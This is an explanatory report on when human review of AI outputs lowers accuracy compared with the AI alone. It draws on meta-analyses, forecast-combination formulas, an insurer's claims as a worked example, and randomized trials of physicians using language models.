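# Human oversight of AI when human participation lowers the quality of the output

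## What oversight is for and what it means to make the output worse

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene when its behaviour or answers call for it. Lawmakers treat it as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In its most familiar form, a person reviews the system's answer and corrects apparent mistakes. This assumes that the corrections improve the output on balance. On some tasks they no longer do, and the system performs better alone than with a person correcting it.

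*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. People working unaided were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction before answering 69%. The combination was therefore 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on the comparison. A travel site that wanted the most accurate filter would use the AI alone. It might still want somebody in charge of the filter, but these results give no reason for that person to go through the reviews.

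### What a person can change

The phrase "human in the loop" is used for both the person who goes through the reviews and the person in charge. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, consider it so vague as to be practically meaningless. It does not distinguish receiving information from controlling the outcome, or a machine that acts unless somebody stops it from one that waits for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses more precise terms: a person "in" the loop approves every decision, a person "on" the loop steps in for exceptions, and a person "over" the loop sets objectives and looks at overall performance. These labels describe the person's role, but accuracy depends more on what the person can change, such as an AI system's decision to pay £1,200 on a claim for water damage.

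| Term | Definition | What happens to the £1,200 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Human input that changes the content of an output, such as an edit, a second estimate or a replacement answer | A claims handler edits the amount, or adds an estimate that the insurer averages with the AI's |
| Override | Rejecting the AI's output and putting one's own answer in its place; a form of contribution | The handler throws out the £1,200 and awards £700 |
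| Veto | Blocking an output without supplying the replacement | The payment does not go out, and the claim is still undecided |
| Audit | Checking outputs to measure how the system performs, usually after they have gone out | The customer has the money; the insurer learns whether the amount was right |
| Escalation | Sending selected cases to a person or a further check before the decision | A specialist or a second system looks at the claim before anyone decides it |

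A contribution adds the person's judgement of the case to the answer, including any mistakes. A veto only allows the person to reject an answer, so another one must then come from somewhere else. If only the handler who refused can supply it, the veto has become an override. An audit cannot make today's claim better or worse. The effect of escalation on quality depends on who or what receives the case and what they may do with it.

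In this report, a reviewer examines individual outputs, while an overseer has authority over the system and may review none of them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction by time scale in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches for declining performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. They add that one person can fill more than one role, so a radiologist can correct reports and also pass on a worrying pattern to the people who can change the tool.

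### Worse than the AI alone

In this report, "worse" means worse than the output of the same AI system with no human changes. In the hotel experiment, people with AI advice did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. The task had two possible answers, so a participant who overrode the AI either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Participants would have scored about 73% by always following the AI. They scored 69%, so they must have spoiled about four more answers per hundred than they corrected. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the same pattern in the public sector, where algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate although their judgements about when to diverge from it are typically wrong.

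A human and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy and distinguish it from "augmentation", which only requires improving on the unaided human. Their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, combinations beat unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger. The second result is the relevant one for a system that already outperforms its reviewers.

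Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and extraction. People working with AI again did better than unaided people, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The shortfall estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (about 9%), because the other experiments didn't test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 when they leave out the outlying experiments. Most research on people working with generative AI has measured whether the AI helps the person, and far fewer experiments can show whether the person helps the AI.

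Whether AI improves people's work is a separate question from whether people improve on the AI's work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students reviewed debt collection cases with or without an AI assistant that checks cases against legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. Students who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. This is the right comparison for a court that will keep a person in the decision whatever happens, but it cannot show by itself that the students improved on the assistant's recommendations. Testing the AI alone as well can change the conclusion. In one trial reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

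### What the verdict depends on

Human input can also improve the output. A task on bird photographs used the same interface and pool of participants as the hotel experiment, with an equally accurate AI. The AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits the split in their pooled results. The kind of task matters too. In the 2024 data, the combinations did worse on decisions between fixed options and better on creating content, although the gain on creating content was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

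Whether human participation makes the output worse can depend on the system, even within one kind of decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they departed from it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose no better than at random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) looked at another pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and found that the tool alone tended to do worse than judges, whether or not they had its advice. Neither result is a reliable basis for a court's policy on a different tool.

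The date of the model matters because a better system leaves fewer mistakes for a person to fix. A filter that is right 73% of the time leaves 27 mistakes in every hundred answers, while one that is right 99% of the time leaves one, along with 99 right answers that a person could wrongly overrule. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found a similar limit with emails in a workplace simulation. When a large language model (LLM) rewrote a person's draft, the result consistently scored higher than the person's own email, but it had trouble beating the model alone where the model already scored near the maximum. (Language models also did the grading, and they may favour the longer emails that models write.) The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis end in mid-2023, and the researchers who conducted it have since warned that findings about earlier AI may not carry over to newer systems. An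 old result, favourable or not, is therefore a reason to test the system now in use.

The measure of quality is sometimes the weakest part of the comparison. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people with language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural. The people appeared to do worse, but this was partly due to an inconsistency in the annotation scheme. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own test of an AI classifier, which counted answers as correct if they matched labels that people had assigned and may have got wrong.

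A valid measure of output quality can still be too narrow. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. They also note that judges weigh deterrence and retribution, which a prediction of reoffending leaves out. A judge who departs from the tool for such a reason will look like a poor forecaster in the data. So a loss of accuracy is strong evidence of worse output when the measure covers the purpose of the decision, as it more or less does when deciding whether a review is fake or genuine, but it is weaker evidence in a sentencing hearing.

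### Five purposes, one of which needs skill at the task

If accuracy were the only reason to involve people, a clear loss against AI alone would settle the matter. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in an automated decision, among them dignity, legitimacy, blame, slowing a process down and protecting somebody's job. Not all of them, they stress, have anything to do with accuracy or efficiency. For a system that outperforms its reviewers, the purposes that matter most are these:

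- catching errors
- setting aims
- assigning responsibility
- hearing objections
- being able to stop or change the system.

Catching errors is the only purpose of oversight that requires the person to be good at the task. The reviewer has to tell wrong answers from right ones without raising too many false alarms. Even mediocre reviewers are worth having when the system is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to garnish their wages without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found 93% of its determinations were wrong, compared with a still dismal 44% where a person had reviewed the accusation.

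Setting aims is different from judging individual cases. Somebody must decide what risk of reoffending counts as high, or how many doubtful claims an insurer should pay to avoid refusing honest ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call choosing such a threshold normative rather than empirical. A person who knows how each kind of mistake affects the people concerned can choose the threshold well and still be a poor judge of individual cases.

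Responsibility comes closest to being an exception. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately answer for a decision if he or she had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. For responsibility in individual cases, that probably amounts to skill at the task. But whoever chose to use the system for these cases, at these settings, can answer for that choice if they have authority over the system and reliable figures on its performance. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who may scrutinise it and what triggers action. Oversight should not create what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, cited by Crootof and colleagues, call a "liability sponge", a reviewer who takes the blame but cannot affect the result.

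A customer whose claim the AI refused may object that the AI overlooked a plumber's letter. Whoever hears the objection must understand it, get the claim reopened and give the customer a reason for the outcome. That takes patience and access to the file, but not a better record than the AI's over thousands of claims. If the same person then decides the claim afresh, that is an override, and their skill at deciding claims matters again.

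To illustrate stopping or changing a system, Gaube and colleagues describe a clinical lead who suspends an AI tool for the conditions on which it has been failing and reports the problem to the vendor. The lead has to recognise the pattern of failures and have the authority to act on it, but doesn't have to read scans better than the tool does.

### The running example: an insurer's claims

The following workload and its figures are invented so that different forms of oversight can be compared using the same numbers. An insurer uses an AI system to decide claims. It could have a person decide them instead, or have a reviewer check the AI's answers and reject the ones that seem wrong.

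| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims that the AI decides each month | 10,000 |
| Share that the AI alone gets wrong | 2% (200 claims) |
| Share that a person alone gets wrong | 8% |
| Reviewer's hit rate: the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects | 60% |
| Reviewer's false rejection rate: the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer rejects | 4% |

The 60% rate applies to the AI's 200 mistakes, and the 4% rate applies to all the other claims, a much larger number. For simplicity, the example assumes that every claim has one right answer, which the insurer could establish with enough work. It also assumes that refusing a valid claim counts the same as paying an invalid one, and that the reviewer judges the last claim of the month as well as the first. The inputs do not specify whether a reviewer who rejects the AI's answer replaces it or only blocks it.

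## How a person's contribution lowers accuracy

Suppose the insurer's AI values some water damage at £1,200 and a claims handler, working separately, values it at £900. The insurer could average the two, which is the simplest way for a person to contribute. Averaging often helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the average can be less accurate than the AI's figure alone, depending on how much weight the handler's estimate gets.

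### The best weight for a second estimate

Bates and Granger derived the best weight for a pair of forecasts in 1969, in a paper that *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, calls seminal. Their method assumes that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Let a be the standard deviation of the AI's errors (roughly, their typical size) and h the standard deviation of the handler's. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if the handler and the AI nearly always err together. If the handler's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

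V = (1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the lowest point:

w = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

The bottom of the fraction is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive whenever they differ. The top is positive only if r is below a/h. A handler who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still deserve some weight if their mistakes are different enough from the AI's. If the handler's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the correlation between their errors must be below 0.5. Above that, the best weight is negative, and any positive weight makes the combined estimate worse than the AI's alone.

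Take a = 1, h = 2 and r = 0.2. The best weight is 0.6/4.2, or about 0.14.

| Weight on the handler's estimate | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 1.00 |
| 0.14 (the best weight) | 0.91 |
| 0.29 (twice the best weight) | 1.00 |
| 0.50 (equal weights) | 1.45 |
| 1 (handler alone) | 4.00 |

The handler has real information, and giving their estimate the best weight cuts the error variance by 9% compared with the AI alone. Averaging the two estimates equally raises it by 45%. The break-even point is always at twice the best weight, because the error curve is symmetrical about its lowest point and using the AI alone means giving the handler's estimate zero weight. In this example, giving the handler's estimate a weight of 30% already does slight harm. An override gives the handler's figure all the weight on that claim.

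The margin shrinks quickly as the AI improves. If the AI's typical error halves and nothing else changes, the best weight drops to about 0.013, and the largest possible gain is less than 0.3% of the AI's error variance. Any weight above about 0.026 is then harmful.

The insurer would also have to estimate the weight from past claims. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show why this often goes badly. Errors in the estimated weight add to the variance of the combined forecast. In the simplest case, where the weight is right on average and its errors are unrelated to the forecasts, the whole benefit of combining disappears once the weight's standard deviation equals the best weight, here 0.14. This is why forecasters often do better with a plain average than with estimated weights. A plain average is a reasonable fallback when forecasters have similar skill,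 but a poor one when one party's errors are twice as large. An insurer with few settled claims would be safer giving the handler's estimate no weight.

### Overrating one's own judgement

People who work with AI usually see its answer and then decide for themselves, as they did in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The weight given to their own judgement is therefore rarely fixed in advance and depends on how good they think that judgement is.

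In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested this on lie detection, a task on which untrained people do no better than chance. Their 373 participants each read ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. Each account came with a score, from "certainly a lie" to "certainly true", that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's judgment. Participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The scores were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and the researchers told each group how accurate its scores were.

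Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true account scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The better AI's own scores had an AUC of 0.90, but the verdicts of the people who used it had an AUC of only 0.76. With the weaker AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So people paid attention to the AI's quality, but their changes either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy substantially.

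Participants also compared themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Those who had the 89% accurate AI averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Across both groups, people who rated themselves more highly tended to move further from the AI's scores.

With the better AI, participants moved its accusations of lying towards "true" by about 17 points on a 100-point scale, but moved its verdicts of truthfulness the other way by only about 3. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to accuse somebody of lying because accusations have negative social consequences. Those consequences might justify demanding more evidence before accusing anyone, but this reluctance cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. Participants must also have changed the order of the accounts, mostly for the worse, because softening all the accusations in the same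 way would have left the order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

The experiment was an online task with no consequences for anyone, and the researchers assigned the AI's confidence levels at random, so high confidence didn't indicate that a verdict was right. People might use a real system's confidence better, but an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues cite, had a similar result with a real classifier. The classifier was 69% accurate alone, and human involvement lowered accuracy to chance level, whether people could overrule the classifier completely or only adjust its verdicts within limits.

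People who know their own accuracy can still overestimate how often they are right when they disagree with the AI. In the running example, the handler alone is right on 92% of claims and the AI on 98%. If each claim is either valid or invalid and their errors are independent, then out of 10,000 claims the handler is right and the AI wrong on 184, while the AI is right and the handler wrong on 784. The handler is right in only 19% of their disagreements, and in fewer still if they tend to make errors on the same claims. A handler who is used to being right 92% of the time may find that hard to believe when looking at a particular file.

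People also accept wrong answers from the AI that they would have caught unaided, which is known as automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which consultants with AI worked faster and completed more on tasks within its abilities. On a task just beyond those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without AI. Accepting a wrong answer does not make the result worse than the AI's alone, but the person then makes fewer corrections to offset the right answers they change to wrong ones.

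### Counting the same evidence twice

A handler and an AI may both have read the same plumber's report. If they reach similar figures, the handler may take this as independent confirmation, even though both figures partly rest on that report. Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out how much it lowers accuracy in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

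In their model, evidence consists of many small clues of equal value, some of which the person has and some of which go into the AI's estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as independent. The average squared error of their final answer is then:

1/T + 2λm/T²

Here m is the strength of the AI's evidence, and T is the combined strength of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and prior knowledge of such cases. Strength is the reciprocal of variance, so stronger evidence means smaller errors. The first term is what the error would be if no clues overlapped, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

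Suppose that the prior knowledge and the person's evidence each have a strength of 1, the AI's evidence has a strength of 3, and a quarter of the AI's clues are ones the person also has. The formulas give these errors:

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.50 |
| The person with the AI, double counting | 0.26 |
| The AI alone | 0.25 |
| The person with the AI, combining both perfectly | 0.245 |

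The person has some evidence that the AI lacks, so a perfect combination of their judgments would be more accurate than the AI alone. But double counting lowers accuracy by more than the extra evidence raises it. As in the hotel-review experiment, the person still does much better with the AI than without it.

Amin and colleagues prove that a person who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. If people keep double counting the clues they share with the AI as it improves, the AI eventually does better alone, and the greater the overlap, the less it has to improve before this happens. When the person already has more than half of the AI's clues, a weak AI can make them less accurate than they would be without it. The model covers only the mistake of double counting. It assumes that people judge the reliability of both sources correctly, which participants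 in the lie-detection experiment did not.

### The evidence from 2020 to 2023, and since

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tests how often these problems outweigh whatever people add. Its 370 effect sizes come from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the gap between human-AI combinations and the better of the human or the AI alone as Hedges' g. This is measured in standard deviations, and negative figures mean the combination was worse.

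| Experiments | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Whether the person or the AI was stronger made the biggest difference. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer had no significant effect on average. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

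These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the experiments used classifiers rather than modern language models, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with fixed options. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the results were changing even within the period, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

Generative AI has not removed the shortfall, however. Vaccaro and colleagues found it again in their 2026 update, which used an almost entirely different set of studies. The update covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably underrepresents the newest models. If those models outperform their human reviewers by a wider margin, the earlier results on the relative strength of people and AI would suggest a larger loss, but that needs testing.

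Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the design of the experiments is partly to blame. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 had any conditions with such feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. They did better by 0.30 when people got both, although the credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

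None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the experiments could account for the pattern. Lack of feedback is still a plausible explanation, because people cannot learn when to distrust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. A claims handler who overrules the AI and never hears how the claim turned out is in the same position as most of the participants.

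### The "no free lunch" theorem

Better self-knowledge would not always prevent a person's contribution from lowering accuracy. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and an AI who are both calibrated, meaning that when either of them gives claims a 90% chance of being valid, exactly 90% of those claims are valid. A fixed rule then turns their two probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or by following whichever party is more confident. They prove that every such rule is less accurate than the *worse* of the two parties in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

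An example with 150 invented claims shows how this can happen:

| Number of claims | Handler's probability that the claim is valid | AI's probability | Claims that are in fact valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 10 |

The handler and the AI are both calibrated. The handler gives a 90% probability to 100 claims, of which 90 are valid, and a 20% probability to 50 claims, of which 10 are valid. The same is true of the AI. If either worked alone and accepted only the claims it rated above 50%, it would get 130 of the 150 right. If the insurer instead averages the two probabilities, the 20 claims on which they disagree each get 55%, so it accepts them all. All 20 are invalid, and the total falls to 120. Following the more confident party gives the same result.

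The handler's probabilities are accurate over all the claims taken together, but not over those on which the AI disagrees, which are the only claims where combining the two makes a difference. An insurer with records of the handler's and the AI's past answers and the outcomes could see that disagreement is a sign of an invalid claim. If it refused all 20 disputed claims, it would get 140 right, more than either the handler or the AI.

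The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- each case has two possible answers
- both kinds of mistake count equally
- the combining rule involves no randomness
- nobody has data on how the two parties' answers and the outcomes go together
- the rule must hold up in every possible situation.

The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but a rule that fails in some settings may still work for a particular insurer. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this limit, independent errors and data on how the parties perform together, though they do not think independence can generally be ensured between a person and an algorithm. The weighting formula for averages also needs this kind of joint information, in the form of r.

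The one exception is that when one party usually decides, the other can safely overrule it if completely certain. A handler could overrule the AI, for example, after noticing that it had approved a claim on a house the company does not insure. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may not hold when the two disagree. This would be a very limited role for the handler, and it works only if "certain" means never wrong, which is stricter than feeling sure.

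### When a person's contribution helps

People can still improve on an AI, most obviously when they have information it lacks. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a doctor who has treated the same patient for years. Such knowledge can let the doctor judge some cases better than the AI, even if the AI is better on average. They also show that a system for assigning each case to a person or an AI has to identify where each is better, which it may be unable to do when the person's advantage comes from information the system cannot observe.

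The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the professionals and the models made different systematic errors, which cancelled out. Berger and colleagues say such gains are well documented where researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Most of the disappointing results come from experiments in which a person looked at the AI's answer and then decided. An organisation that wants human input could therefore collect the person's estimate before showing them the AI's, and use past results to decide how much weight to give the person's estimate.

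Only measurement can show how much human and AI errors differ, and the early evidence from forecasting is not encouraging. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human and language model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

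It may be possible to build AI whose information overlaps less with that of its users. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports research by Moehring suggesting that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information that people do not already have, can produce a better team. If the AI in the earlier example is replaced with one whose typical error is 5% larger but unrelated to the handler's, the weighting formula gives an error variance of 0.86 at the best weight, instead of 0.91. To achieve this, the handler's estimate must get the right weight, which is now about 0.22. With equal weights, the error variance is 1.28, compared with 1.10 for the weaker AI alone and 1.00 for the AI it replaced.

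Creative work is the most promising area in the meta-analysis, though the gain of 0.19 rests on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks combine different kinds of work. Making a picture, for example, takes an idea of what it should look like and then a lot of routine filling in, which an AI can do as well as a person or better. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer to the same question, and one had to be dropped.

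Decisions can be divided up as well, but only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results when people and AI divided the work to some extent, but they treat this as an idea for future experiments to test, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. At the insurer, a handler could phone the customer to ask when the leak began and add the answer to the file, and the AI could then set the payment.

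## What trials of clinical decision support show

Medicine has unusually direct evidence on what people add to an AI's answers, because several trials have compared physicians with a language model, physicians without one, and the model alone on the same cases. Most used vignettes, which are written patient descriptions that include the history, examination findings and test results. A high score therefore shows good reasoning from information that was already gathered. Only a few trials have measured whether real patients got better.

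### From a chat window to a designed workflow

The best-known trial tested GPT-4 in late 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT interface as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the reference sources. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from.

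Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 three times without physicians, and its median score was 92%.

The physicians, whose answers scored 76%, never saw the AI answers that scored 92%, so the trial did not compare the AI's output with a human-edited version of it. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt behind the AI's answers, whereas the physicians typed whatever they liked. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might have helped, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation.

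Physicians got more out of GPT-4 when the task was deciding what to do for a patient. Such decisions may have no single right answer. For example, a large lung nodule might call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only for repeat scans in one with a limited life expectancy. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five such cases, with new information arriving in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After adjustment, assisted physicians scored 0.9 points lower than the model, with a confidence interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. The result is therefore compatible with a small gain or loss from the physicians' involvement.

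Graders in this trial gave points for correct suggestions and deducted none for wrong ones, which favours long answers. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. The groups differed little in possible harm, which was rated separately. Severe harm was possible in 7.7% of the assisted responses and 7.5% of the others. The assisted physicians also took about two minutes longer per case.

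Several of the researchers behind the Goh trial then tried to improve how physicians used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same vignettes and scoring scheme with 70 physicians. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions, so that a physician only had to paste in the case to get a full set of diagnoses and next steps. The system then compared its answers with the physician's, showed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's answers before giving their own, while the other answered first, which also gave the researchers a score for physicians using only conventional resources.

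| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician answers first (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

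The model had not become better at these cases. Its median score was 89.5%, compared with 92% in the earlier trial. Unaided physicians also scored about the same in both trials. The main change was that every physician received a complete answer from a well-prompted model instead of having to extract one through conversation. The physicians also had more experience with chatbots. Six of the 70 in the later trial had never used one, compared with five of the 25 who had GPT-4 in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement, but a comparison between two separate trials can't rule out the effect of experience.

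The assisted physicians still did not outscore the AI. They averaged 85% and 82%, compared with the AI's 87%, but these differences were too small to rule out chance. The scoring may also have understated the AI's ability, because the AI listed seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted only the first three.

When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's answers, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who saw the AI's answers from the start scored another 8.9 points higher on these parts. One possible reason is that the physicians' answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first. This rose to 48% when the physician's answers were in the prompt, although the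 model was instructed to disregard them.

A person can therefore affect an AI's output without editing it. Some of the extra agreement may have been warranted, but a second opinion that echoes the first is of little use as a check. An organisation that asks people for their own estimate before showing them the AI's should withhold that estimate from the AI until the AI has answered.

Too few trials are comparable for pooling to settle much. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published up to June 2025 and found ten eligible ones, of which only two provided comparable overall scores for diagnosis or management. In those two, clinicians with a language model scored 4.88 percentage points higher than clinicians without one, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 9.12. But the prediction interval, which estimates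 what a new setting might show, ran from about 32 points worse to 41 points better. Documentation also improved, though factual error rates of about 26% to 36% undermined the gain. In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians working with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

### What physicians do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that used deliberate mistakes to test whether physicians notice errors in AI recommendations. The 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six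 for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that the 14-point drop is not simply automation bias, and the trial's design allows other explanations. The trial had no unaided group, so it could not show which cases the physicians would have got right by themselves. Some of the drop could come from having good advice on fewer cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, good advice raised scores from 75% to as much as 85%. If it had the same effect here, withholding it on half the cases would by itself lower the average by about five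 points. The cases and physicians were different, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the drop reflects some loss of help as well as some harm from the errors.

The physicians also corrected many of the errors. Those with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered vignettes, the first group must have got about 62% of the altered ones right, or about 54% using the trial's adjusted difference. Someone who always followed the planted errors would have got none of the altered ones right. Physician review can therefore be valuable when an AI is wrong half the time, though not necessarily when it is rarely wrong.

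### Physicians signing off an AI's consultations

In these vignette trials, the physician wrote the final answer and the AI advised. Under sign-off, the AI interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, and a physician must approve both before the patient receives them.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI. The system exchanged text messages with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, asking questions but giving no medical advice. It then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could edit both, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. These supervising physicians also reviewed notes on the same scenarios by early-career physicians and by a group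 of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each note.

Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The supervisors' edits to the AI's notes improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13, and left its quality unchanged in 43. Their edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten. The supervisors helped more often when the original work was weaker. According to an automated grader, the AI ranked the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two human groups.

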